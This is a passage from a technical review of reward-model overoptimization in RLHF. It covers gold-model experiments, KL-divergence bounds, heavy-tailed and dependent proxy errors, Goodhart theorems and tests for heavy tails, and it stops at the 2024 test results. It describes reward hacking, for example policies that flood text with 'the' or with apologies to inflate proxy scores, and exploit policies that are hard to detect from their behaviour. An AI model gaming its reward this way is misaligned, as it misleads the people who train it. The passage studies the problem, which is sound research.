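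Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. It is therefore unclear whether the gains from DPO fall to zero at four times the peak's KL or at 7.4 times. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell such similar curves apart.

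The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies had helped before. The result therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

Training statistics did not help find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of summaries and how good the model's own summaries were. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

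### Replications with newer models

Later gold-model experiments support the main pattern. In one test, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a much smaller proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons. This proxy was less accurate than one trained on a larger dataset, and overoptimization under PPO began earlier.

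Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, enough to trace best-of-n up to about 8 nats. The peak rose very slowly as the amount of feedback increased. The pattern was much the same when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. They did not train any policies, so they did not test the reinforcement learning formula.

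Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report more complicated results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied creative writing, using language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on stories, and it agreed with 79% of votes it hadn't seen. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts and then supplied the preferences for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for comparison.

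The researchers rated each stage of training on an Elo scale, with separate ratings from the proxy judge and the gold judge. In one run, the proxy rating rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460 while the gold rating fell by 301. A 301-point drop means the gold judge would prefer the step 320 model's story to the step 460 model's about 85% of the time.

Individual readings were noisy. Another run's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in only ten steps, so the highest single reading doesn't reliably show where the peak is.

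Larger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The effect of policy size depended on the type of judge. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings when the judge gave a verdict directly, but peaked earlier when it reasoned first. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. Gao and colleagues did not find that larger policies peaked earlier, but they compared peaks by KL rather than by training step and used a different kind of reward model.

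Accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor predictor of which judge would train the better policy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, yet the direct judges produced policies with higher gold peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even within a single reasoning judge's training run, a checkpoint with 79% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82%. The harmful errors are those the judge makes on the unusual stories that the policy learns to write, and a fixed test set of ordinary stories doesn't measure them.

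Raychev and colleagues did not fit a formula in KL, because their saved KL values had been smoothed and they could not fully reconstruct how. They varied the penalty coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, so the peak may lie at a penalty weaker than any they tried.

### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

A gold curve doesn't show the gold model's own mistakes, as the riddle illustrates. The standard answer is "a sponge", but the gold model scored the pothole answer higher. For this riddle, the gold curve therefore showed an improvement at n = 30,000 that most people would call a mistake.

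Based on the gold ratings that Raychev and colleagues report, stories from policies with direct judges should have beaten those from policies with reasoning judges about 69% of the time in one setting and 82% in another. When the researchers had a different language model compare the stories, the direct judges' policies won 43% and 63% of the time, or 42 of 80 comparisons overall. In the first setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy at its gold peak began with the same line, so a reader who saw several of them would probably not consider them good writing.

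A gold curve probably peaks later than true reward does. Under exponential tilting, gold reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy reaches zero. Gold reward is true reward plus the gold model's error. If that error still has a positive covariance with the proxy at the gold peak, then the covariance between true reward and the proxy must be negative, so true reward is already falling. A positive covariance is likely because the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels and picked up some of its errors. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will tend to overrate them too, and the experiment will count longer answers as better.

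Gold and proxy reward models built from the same model family may make the same errors. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies, but they still trained the proxies on the gold model's labels.

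*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots gold reward over repeated rounds of feedback and argues that a gold model much larger than the proxies can reasonably stand in for human labelers. The size difference does recreate one feature of the real situation, in which people's judgments are richer than a small model can capture, but it doesn't make the gold model's preferences any closer to people's.

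Gold models usually give perfectly consistent labels, unlike people, but this difference seems to be a smaller concern. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, peak gold reward still grew with the amount of feedback in much the same way. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow, unlike a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for length.

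Human judgments near the expected peak would be the most direct check. Detecting a 55% preference between two policies takes about 800 comparisons at a 5% significance level and 80% power, so a ten-point curve would take about 8,000. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of nearly 65,000 comparisons in 2020. Collecting human judgments for a full curve for every proxy would be expensive, but a developer can roughly locate the peak with a gold model and then pay people to compare a few policies on either side of it.

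## What a KL budget guarantees when tails are light

If extreme values of true reward are rare enough under the reference policy, a KL budget limits how far a policy's mean true reward can be from the reference policy's. This limit holds for any proxy, however bad, and any optimization method, whereas the measured curves describe particular proxies and training methods.

### Deriving the bound

The guarantee rests on the entropy inequality. For any policy π and any function f of the output,

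E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[e^f]

where E_π is the average under π and E₀ is the average under the reference policy. To prove it, tilt the reference policy by e^f and call the result π_f, so that π_f = π₀e^f / E₀[e^f]. Writing out the divergence of π from π_f gives

KL(π‖π_f) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[f] + ln E₀[e^f]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging it gives the inequality.

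Now let μ be the mean true reward under the reference policy, and set f = t(V − μ) for some positive number t. If π is within a budget of K nats, dividing by t gives

E_π[V] − μ ≤ K/t + (1/t) ln E₀[e^(t(V−μ))]

The last term depends on the tails of V. True reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln E₀[e^(t(V−μ))] is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, positive or negative. Roughly, this means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most K/t + σ²t/2. Since this is true for every positive t, we can pick the t that makes it smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so

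E_π[V] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

The same argument applied to −V gives the same limit on losses. Mean true reward can therefore rise or fall by at most 1σ at 0.5 nats, 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound in both directions and notes that no better algorithm can avoid it. Aouad and colleagues apply the same inequality to gains, alongside a separate limit set by the amount of feedback.

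The bound's tightness depends on the distribution. If V is Gaussian and the proxy is perfect, tilting raises the mean by λσ² at a divergence of K = λ²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2K). A Gaussian reward therefore achieves the square-root bound, although *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unachievable. The paper also gives an exact formula for every distribution, in which the gain in proxy reward under tilting equals the sum of the two divergences, KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π), divided by λ.

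A reward confined to an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most w/2. The one-point length bonus from the first section therefore has σ at most 0.5. At a KL divergence of 0.38 nats, the bound limits the rise in the average bonus to 0.44, and tilting raised it by 0.40.

### Why ratings can underestimate σ

The parameter σ is never smaller than the standard deviation, but it can be far larger. Suppose that outputs have a true reward of −1 if they include a harmful act and 0 otherwise, and that the reference policy performs the act once in a million outputs. The standard deviation of V is then 0.001. A policy that always performs the act has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference policy, and its expected true reward is about 1 lower, so the bound can only hold if σ is at least 1/√27.6, or 0.19.

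Someone who used the standard deviation instead would promise a loss of no more than 0.005 at 13.8 nats, but the actual loss could be 1. The estimate could be even worse in practice, because a few thousand ratings would probably include no harmful acts. To use the bound as a safety guarantee, a developer has to know how bad the worst outcomes are and roughly how rare they are, and ordinary ratings contain little information about either.

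The bound also applies only to averages. If the budget K is an average over prompts and the same σ applies to each prompt, the average change in true reward is still at most σ√(2K). But the true reward on a single prompt with a divergence of 100 nats could change by up to about 14σ.

### Exponential and heavy lower tails

Some light-tailed rewards are not sub-Gaussian. An exponential tail, for example, is light but much heavier than a Gaussian one. Mroueh gives a version of the bound for such cases. If ln E₀[e^(t(V−μ))] is at most σ²t²/(2(1 − ct)) for all t between 0 and 1/c, then the gain is at most

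σ√(2K) + cK

The second term matters little for small budgets but dominates for large ones. With σ = c = 1, which fits an exponential distribution of rate 1, the bound at 8 nats is 12, compared with 4 without the second term. For losses, the condition has to hold for −V.

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a fixed KL budget bounds the mean of any light-tailed quantity, and that the mean returns to its original value as the budget shrinks to zero. The entropy inequality gives a short proof. A light tail makes E₀[e^(tV)] finite for some positive t, so the gain is bounded. When K is tiny, choosing a suitably small t brings the bound close to zero.

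Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail by high values only, so their theorem on its own limits gains but not losses. Limiting losses also requires the lower tail of V to be light. They prove that when a quantity has a heavy upper tail, some policy at an arbitrarily small KL divergence gives it an arbitrarily high mean. If V has a heavy lower tail, then −V has a heavy upper tail, so within any KL budget, however small, some policy does an arbitrarily large amount of harm on average.

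For example, suppose that under the reference policy the probability of losing more than x points is 1/x³, for x above one. Losses above 1,000 points then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and lowers mean true reward by about 15 points. Losses above a million points have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. Raising that to 0.01% takes only 0.003 nats but lowers the mean by about 150 points, ten times as much.

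Training would find such a policy only if the proxy gave these disasters high scores, or at least failed to penalize them, but the KL budget does not rule the policy out. This is a realistic worry for some agents. Financial returns are known to have heavy tails, so the results of an agent that trades on someone's behalf may well have a heavy lower tail.

### When a proxy gain guarantees a true gain

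So far the bound limits how much harm a policy can do. Applied to the error, it can also show that a policy has improved. The gain in proxy reward is the gain in true reward plus the rise in mean error. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_X, its mean can rise by at most σ_X√(2K), so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_X√(2K)

A developer can measure the proxy gain and the divergence directly. If σ_X is 0.5 and the policy is 2 nats from the reference, any proxy gain above one point guarantees that true reward has risen. This holds even if the error depends on true reward.

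σ_X is again hard to know. A reward model may be accurate on nearly everything the reference chatbot writes and badly wrong on a few rare answers, and those few answers can determine σ_X.

Mroueh also considers a proxy whose error never exceeds ε in size. For best-of-n, the true gain then falls short of the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. That distance is at most 0.47 for n = 4 and 0.95 for n = 100. The bound on the shortfall therefore approaches 2ε as n grows, and any proxy gain larger than 2ε guarantees some true gain. Limiting the error on every possible answer is a strong assumption, since the policy may write answers that nobody has checked.

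### Independent errors

These guarantees cover the worst policy within a KL budget. The result of optimizing the proxy depends on how the proxy's error relates to true reward. In the simplest case, the two are independent, so the error in an answer's score gives no information about the answer's quality.

If p(v) and q(x) are the probabilities of V and X under the reference policy, their joint probability is p(v)q(x). Tilting multiplies this by e^(λ(v+x)), which is e^(λv) times e^(λx). The tilted distribution therefore splits into two factors:

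[p(v)e^(λv) / Z_V] × [q(x)e^(λx) / Z_X]

True reward V and error X stay independent, and each is tilted separately. V therefore has exactly the distribution it would have had with a perfect proxy and the same λ, so under a fixed KL penalty, independent errors don't reduce true reward. They do increase the total divergence, which is the divergence of V plus the divergence of X. Under a KL budget, the error uses up part of the budget and leaves less for improving V.

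If the errors are independent and the tilt exists, more tilting also never lowers mean true reward. As λ increases, mean true reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of V under the tilted policy, which can't be negative.

The Gaussian case has a simple formula. Let V, X and U have standard deviations σ_V, σ_X and σ_U. Tilting raises the mean of V by λσ_V², and the total divergence is λ²σ_U²/2. Setting the divergence equal to K gives

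true gain = ρσ_V√(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between U and V. If the error has the same variance as true reward, ρ is 0.71, and the policy needs twice the divergence that it would need with a perfect proxy to reach the same true reward. The formula also holds when V and X are jointly Gaussian but dependent. If ρ is negative, true reward falls from the start.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find much the same when optimization keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold. They assume that goal and error are jointly Gaussian and that the goal has the larger variance, which ensures that the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the outputs that pass increases without limit, but the correlation between goal and proxy among those outputs shrinks to zero. The scores that pass a high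 threshold are all close together, so they explain little of the remaining variation in the goal. They call this benign Goodhart. A weak correlation among the top-scoring outputs is therefore poor evidence that optimization has gone too far.

### An exponential error

A slightly heavier error changes the result a good deal. Let V be standard normal and let X be independent and exponential with rate 1. Tilting raises the mean of V by λ and lowers the rate of the error from 1 to 1 − λ, so λ has to stay below 1. The divergence is

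K = λ²/2 + ln(1 − λ) + λ/(1 − λ)

The first term comes from true reward and the rest from the error. As λ approaches 1, the error's contribution grows without limit, while the gain in true reward stays below 1.

| KL divergence (nats) | True gain | Proxy gain | True gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 7.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| 95 | 0.99 | 100 | 13.8 |

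The first 0.43 nats of KL divergence give half of the available true reward. Increasing the divergence from 7.1 to 95 nats adds 0.09 points of true reward and about 90 points of proxy reward. Selecting outputs above a high threshold leads to the same ceiling of 1 on true reward, so the ceiling is not specific to tilting.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The exponential error produces the weak form. A developer who kept optimizing would waste effort and might lose some of the chatbot's other abilities, but would not lower true reward.

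### Conditions for unlimited improvement

Kwa and colleagues give two theorems under which true reward grows without limit, and the exponential case shows why their conditions matter.

Theorem 4, as printed, assumes that V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. Its conclusion is that, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the mean of V goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The error in the example is exponential, and therefore light-tailed, yet the true gain stays below 1. When β is 1 or less, the tilt would need a λ of at least 1, and no optimal policy exists.

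The conclusion is correct under stronger conditions than the theorem states. V and X must be independent, and E₀[e^(λV)] and E₀[e^(λX)] must be finite for every positive λ. Kwa and colleagues require independence in their discussion but leave it out of the theorem. Their printed proof is also circular, because it assumes that the limit is infinite, which is what it sets out to prove.

The factorization gives a sound proof, which can ignore the error because V is tilted separately. For any level c, the total weight on outputs with V below c is at most e^(λc), while the weight on those with V above c + 1 is at least e^(λ(c+1)) times their original probability. That probability is positive because V has no upper bound. As λ grows, the ratio of the first weight to the second shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ), so the probability that V is above c approaches 1.

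Theorem 6 concerns selection above a threshold. It also assumes independence, and it requires that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, approach zero as t grows. Gaussian errors meet this condition, but exponential errors don't, since their ratio is always 1/e, or 37%. The condition matters because an output with true reward v passes a threshold t only if its error exceeds t − v. When the threshold is high and the error's tail falls this quickly, one extra point of true reward makes passing far more likely, so selection keeps favoring better outputs.

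Real reward models are unlikely to have independent errors. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the threshold results, the researchers say they assumed independence to study regressional Goodhart on its own. Earlier work had covered cases where pursuing one goal directly damages another.

### How dependence produces a decline

If independent errors with light tails can't make true reward fall under tilting, they can't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Heavy-tailed errors are one possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and true reward are dependent, and in a simple model, dependence is enough to make true reward fall.

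In an extreme version of the length example, the reward model scores only length. Let the proxy reward L be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, and suppose L is standard normal under the reference policy. People like some extra detail but dislike very long answers, so let the true reward be aL − bL², with a and b positive.

Tilting by e^(λL) shifts the whole distribution of lengths up by λ and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence is λ²/2, so λ = √(2K). The average of L rises by λ and the average of L² rises by λ², which gives

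true gain = a√(2K) − 2bK

In terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, this is d(√2·a − 2b·d). Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-n, where their α corresponds to √2·a and their β to 2b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true gain is 0.75 points at 0.5 nats and peaks at 1 point at 2 nats. It then falls to 0.75 points at 4.5 nats and to zero at 8 nats. At 12.5 nats the policy is 1.25 points worse than the reference, although the proxy reward has risen throughout.

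None of the tails in this example is heavy. Very low true rewards and very large errors both come from the term −bL², which has an exponential tail. The turn in true reward is an example of extremal Goodhart, and it comes entirely from the relationship between length and quality, which is positive for ordinary answers and negative for very long ones.

Best-of-n itself behaves similarly in this model. Its true gain peaks at about 1.2 points with n around 30, or 2.4 nats. It does slightly better than tilting because it also narrows the spread of lengths, which avoids some of the longest answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with exact tilting on a summarization task and a safety task, for n up to 10,000. Best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. This difference may partly explain why the tilting formula matches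 the fit for best-of-n but not the fit for reinforcement learning.

The guarantees hold in the length model, but they are much more conservative than the actual curve. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the exponential-tail bound allows a loss of up to 8.2 points at 8 nats, where optimizing for length causes no net loss. The bound must cover every policy, including one that shortens answers, which would lose 8 points at the same divergence. Applying the bound to the error guarantees some true gain up to about 3.3 nats, while the actual gain disappears at 8 nats.

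The Gaussian results do not extend to every light-tailed goal and error. In the length model both are light-tailed, and true reward still falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi claim in their abstract that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, but they prove this only for jointly Gaussian pairs.

Kwa and colleagues give their own example in which the error depends on true reward, and it shows that mean true reward can fall under selection even when the proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. True reward V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass have V between −1 and 1 and a large error. Kwa and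 colleagues give the limit of mean true reward as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because among these outputs those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass. Mean true reward falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, then slowly climbs toward that limit.

Large errors in a proxy do not necessarily reduce the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by tilting toward a flawed proxy instead of a perfect one at the same penalty. They conclude that the loss grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, but in their expression it is zero for independent errors of any size. They also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n if the errors average out to zero across models. A length bias shared by all the models would violate that condition.

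### Forecasting the turn from reference samples

Under tilting, answers with the same proxy score keep their relative probabilities, so the curve of true gain depends only on how proxy scores are distributed and on the average true reward at each score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express this as a covariance under the reference policy:

true gain = Cov₀(V, e^(λU) / E₀[e^(λU)])

The formula holds for any kind of dependence. A developer could sample answers from the untuned chatbot, have people judge them, and forecast the true gain for any λ without training anything. In experiments, which used reward-model scores throughout, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but took longer when the penalty was weak.

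A decline is also most likely when the penalty is weak. With b = 0.25, quality starts to fall once answers are two standard deviations longer than average. About 2.3% of the reference chatbot's answers are longer than that, so 1,000 samples would include about 23 of them. With b = 0.1, quality starts to fall at five standard deviations, and only one answer in 3.5 million is that long. Gains would peak at 12.5 nats, but quality would rise with length across all the sampled answers, so any forecast of the peak would depend on extrapolating the curve.

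## Heavy-tailed errors and how to test for them

A KL budget limits how far the mean of a light-tailed quantity can move, but it doesn't limit the mean of a heavy-tailed one. If a proxy's error has a heavy upper tail, a policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy and getting no better. Kwa and colleagues prove this in several steps, which show what a developer would have to check to rule out this failure.

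### A large gain from a tiny divergence

Theorem 1 is about a single heavy-tailed number, such as the score of a random response from the reference policy. One can raise its mean by c by picking a very high score t and raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t. This makes all scores above t more likely by the same factor and scores below t slightly less likely. Scores above t average more than t, so for large t they add at least c to the mean.

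If P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most

(c/t) × ln(1/P(t))

A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. This holds for any c, so bounding the divergence does not limit the gain, however small the bound is.

Take an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above one. Its standard deviation is only 0.87, and the values above any level x average 1.5x. Here are three ways to raise its mean by 15 points:

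| Errors above | New probability | Times likelier than before | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 10¹⁹ | 0.0000004 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the logarithm of the increase in probability less than triples, but the extreme output becomes a million times rarer, so the divergence shrinks. For comparison, raising the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 by 15 points takes 112.5 nats. The same increase takes 12.2 nats for an exponential distribution with rate 1, which is only just light-tailed.

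### From scores to language models

A language model outputs tokens rather than scores, so Theorem 3 extends the construction to policies. The theorem relies on the fact that, in RLHF, adding a token to a text has a predictable result and the score depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the probability of every complete response by the factor that Theorem 1 assigns to its score. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the divergence between the new and original distributions over responses is no larger than the divergence between their distributions over scores. Any distribution over texts can be generated by picking each token with its probability given the text so far, so a policy that produces the new distribution exists.

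The proof does not directly cover agents in unpredictable environments. For example, a trading agent can choose riskier trades, but it can't make the market more likely to move in its favor.

Corollary 1 covers the case where true reward is light-tailed. Its mean can then rise only slightly when the divergence is small, so there are policies whose divergence shrinks to zero and whose proxy reward grows without limit, while their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This holds whether or not the error is independent of true reward. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" can mislead here, because the corollary shows only that the optimization fails to improve true reward in the limit. A much worse outcome is possible if true reward has a heavy lower tail.

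These policies would be hard to spot from their behavior. The one in the second row of the table acts like the reference policy in all but one response in 100,000, so someone reading 10,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing odd. The policies would be easier to spot from their scores, since a single score above a million would stand out in a training log.

### Agents that accept anything above a threshold

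Theorem 5 shows the same failure without KL divergence, for an agent that picks at random among all outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold. This is one way to model an agent that settles for "good enough". The theorem assumes that true reward V and error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The error must also be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because just one of them is very large. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. At large values t, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

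As the threshold rises, the mean true reward of the accepted outputs returns to the reference policy's mean. An output with true reward v needs an error above t − v to pass a threshold t. Under the power law, an output with a true reward of 2 is only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100 than one with a true reward of 0, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. With a standard Gaussian error and a threshold of 10, the better output would be about 80 million times more likely to pass.

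The full proof must also account for other ways an output can pass. An output might pass because V alone is close to t, but V's tail is too light for this to happen often. It might also pass because V and X are both fairly large, but for subexponential errors this is much rarer than one huge error.

The numbers below are for a standard normal true reward and the power-law error. Picking at random from a share s of the reference policy's outputs has a divergence of ln(1/s).

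| Threshold | Share of outputs that pass | KL divergence (nats) | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.03 |

Accepting any output above a threshold protects true reward only if the threshold is low. An agent that accepts the top 10% of outputs does well, but one that accepts only the top 0.1% loses most of the benefit.

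Strong selection on a proxy can be counterproductive even when the proxy correlates highly with the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an independent power-law error. As a rough guide, they find that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

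If true reward has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses. Extreme scores then come mostly from outputs that really are excellent, so selecting hard works well.

### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that under a KL penalty, the policies in Corollary 1 are one family of high-scoring policies among many. They think training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, in which case true reward could also rise.

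They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, using divergence for exploits raises the proxy reward more than using it for quality, so quality falls. They expect true reward to end up near its starting level, but they argue this informally and don't prove it.

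A response with a reference probability of one in 10¹⁸ would almost certainly never appear in a training run, so reinforcement learning couldn't directly learn to repeat it. But training could reach it gradually if, at each stage, the policy is likely enough to produce a response with a slightly larger error.

Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO on a proxy reward that had a heavy-tailed error. The proxy was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a target divergence. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can exploit a heavy-tailed error, but the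 researchers had added this error deliberately and made it easy to exploit.

They also simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with independent true rewards and errors. Errors mattered less than true reward in ordinary samples, and all but one of the error distributions had half the standard deviation of true reward. With Gaussian errors, true reward kept rising. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which is extremely heavy-tailed, selection never increased true reward.

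Capping the score of every response rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise their mean by at most 0.012. The cap has to apply to each response because, if training instead applies a bounded function to the average score, a policy can reach the maximum through a few extreme responses, with almost no divergence and without improving quality.

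Capping has a drawback when real outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid larger losses if all losses beyond some point counted the same. Zhang and colleagues show that limits on some other divergences also rule out these policies.

### When the error depends on true reward

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that introduced the threshold result, objected to the assumption that error and true reward are independent. The reviewer argued that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Two examples involve errors that don't look like random noise. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of smiling people. An expert can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but perhaps not if the proposal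 is a work of superhuman manipulation.

The researchers agreed that independence is unrealistic but defended it as a simple starting point. Some features of a proposal improve both the proposal and its rating, while others, such as an optimistic tone, improve only the rating. In a later exchange about the KL results, they accepted that without independence, true reward depends mostly on how good the outputs with the largest errors are. They saw no reason to expect high true reward from an outcome that people had overrated by 10 trillion points.

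The objection seems right, and it makes heavy tails less central. Corollary 1 holds without independence, but the threshold result does not, and a real policy's true reward could end up well below its starting level. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed. The error was harmful because the responses that exploited it were poor, and nothing in the paper's account requires a heavy tail.

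Besides the benign Goodhart effect described earlier, Majka and El-Mhamdi define two worse outcomes of stricter selection. In weak Goodhart, the goal stays below its maximum, and in strong Goodhart, it falls to its minimum. In the threshold example above, true reward rises and then returns to its starting point. This is strong Goodhart under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's older definition but only weak Goodhart under Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

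Their main example shows that errors with a lighter tail can reduce the goal value more. The goal value has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the error has a power-law tail, and outputs with a low goal value tend to have larger errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², outputs with errors above 10 have a mean goal value of 0.01. If the chance is 1/x³, such errors are rarer, but the mean goal value of those outputs is only 0.001. As selection becomes stricter, the mean goal value falls toward zero in both cases, and it falls faster with the lighter tail.

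El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can even make the average goal value fall without limit. In their worst case, all this takes is an error whose tail is slightly heavier when the goal value is very low. A developer who checked only for bias and spread would miss the problem, because the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

### Four ways to look for a heavy tail

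The simplest test is to sample many responses from the reference policy and plot their scores. One or two scores far above the rest suggest a heavy tail. But the plot gives almost no information about responses too rare to be likely to appear in the sample. If a heavy-tailed fault affects one response in a million, a sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing it.

A quantile plot is a more careful test on the same sample. The developer sorts the scores and plots them against the values expected from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. The exponential distribution is a more useful comparison here because it lies at the boundary between light and heavy tails. Against an exponential, the plot flattens at the top if the scores have a lighter tail and keeps getting steeper if they have a heavy one.

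The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down the list:

H = (1/k) Σ ln(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁), for i = 1 to k

For a tail that falls like 1/xᵃ, H is about 1/a, so the power law above would give about 0.33. The developer repeats the calculation for many values of k. With a heavy power-law tail, H should be stable over a wide range of k, while with a light tail it keeps drifting.

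The estimator has two weaknesses for reward models. First, it depends on ratios of scores, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A score of 8 with a cutoff of 4 contributes 0.69 to the average. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which responses are preferred, but it lowers that contribution to 0.25. Second, the estimator is designed for power laws. For a tail like exp(−√x), the estimate drifts toward zero, much as it would for a Gaussian, even though that tail is heavy and Theorem 1 applies to it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) nevertheless calculates the estimator for each prompt and uses the result to decide how aggressively to select responses.

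The fourth test searches directly for high-scoring text. A program starts from a sequence of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. This can find outputs too rare to appear in a sample of feasible size. To judge the danger, the developer also needs each output's probability under the reference policy, because a high score matters less if reaching it requires a large divergence from that policy.

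### What the tests found in 2024

Kwa and colleagues applied these tests to two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also had a Llama 2 chatbot write 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling.

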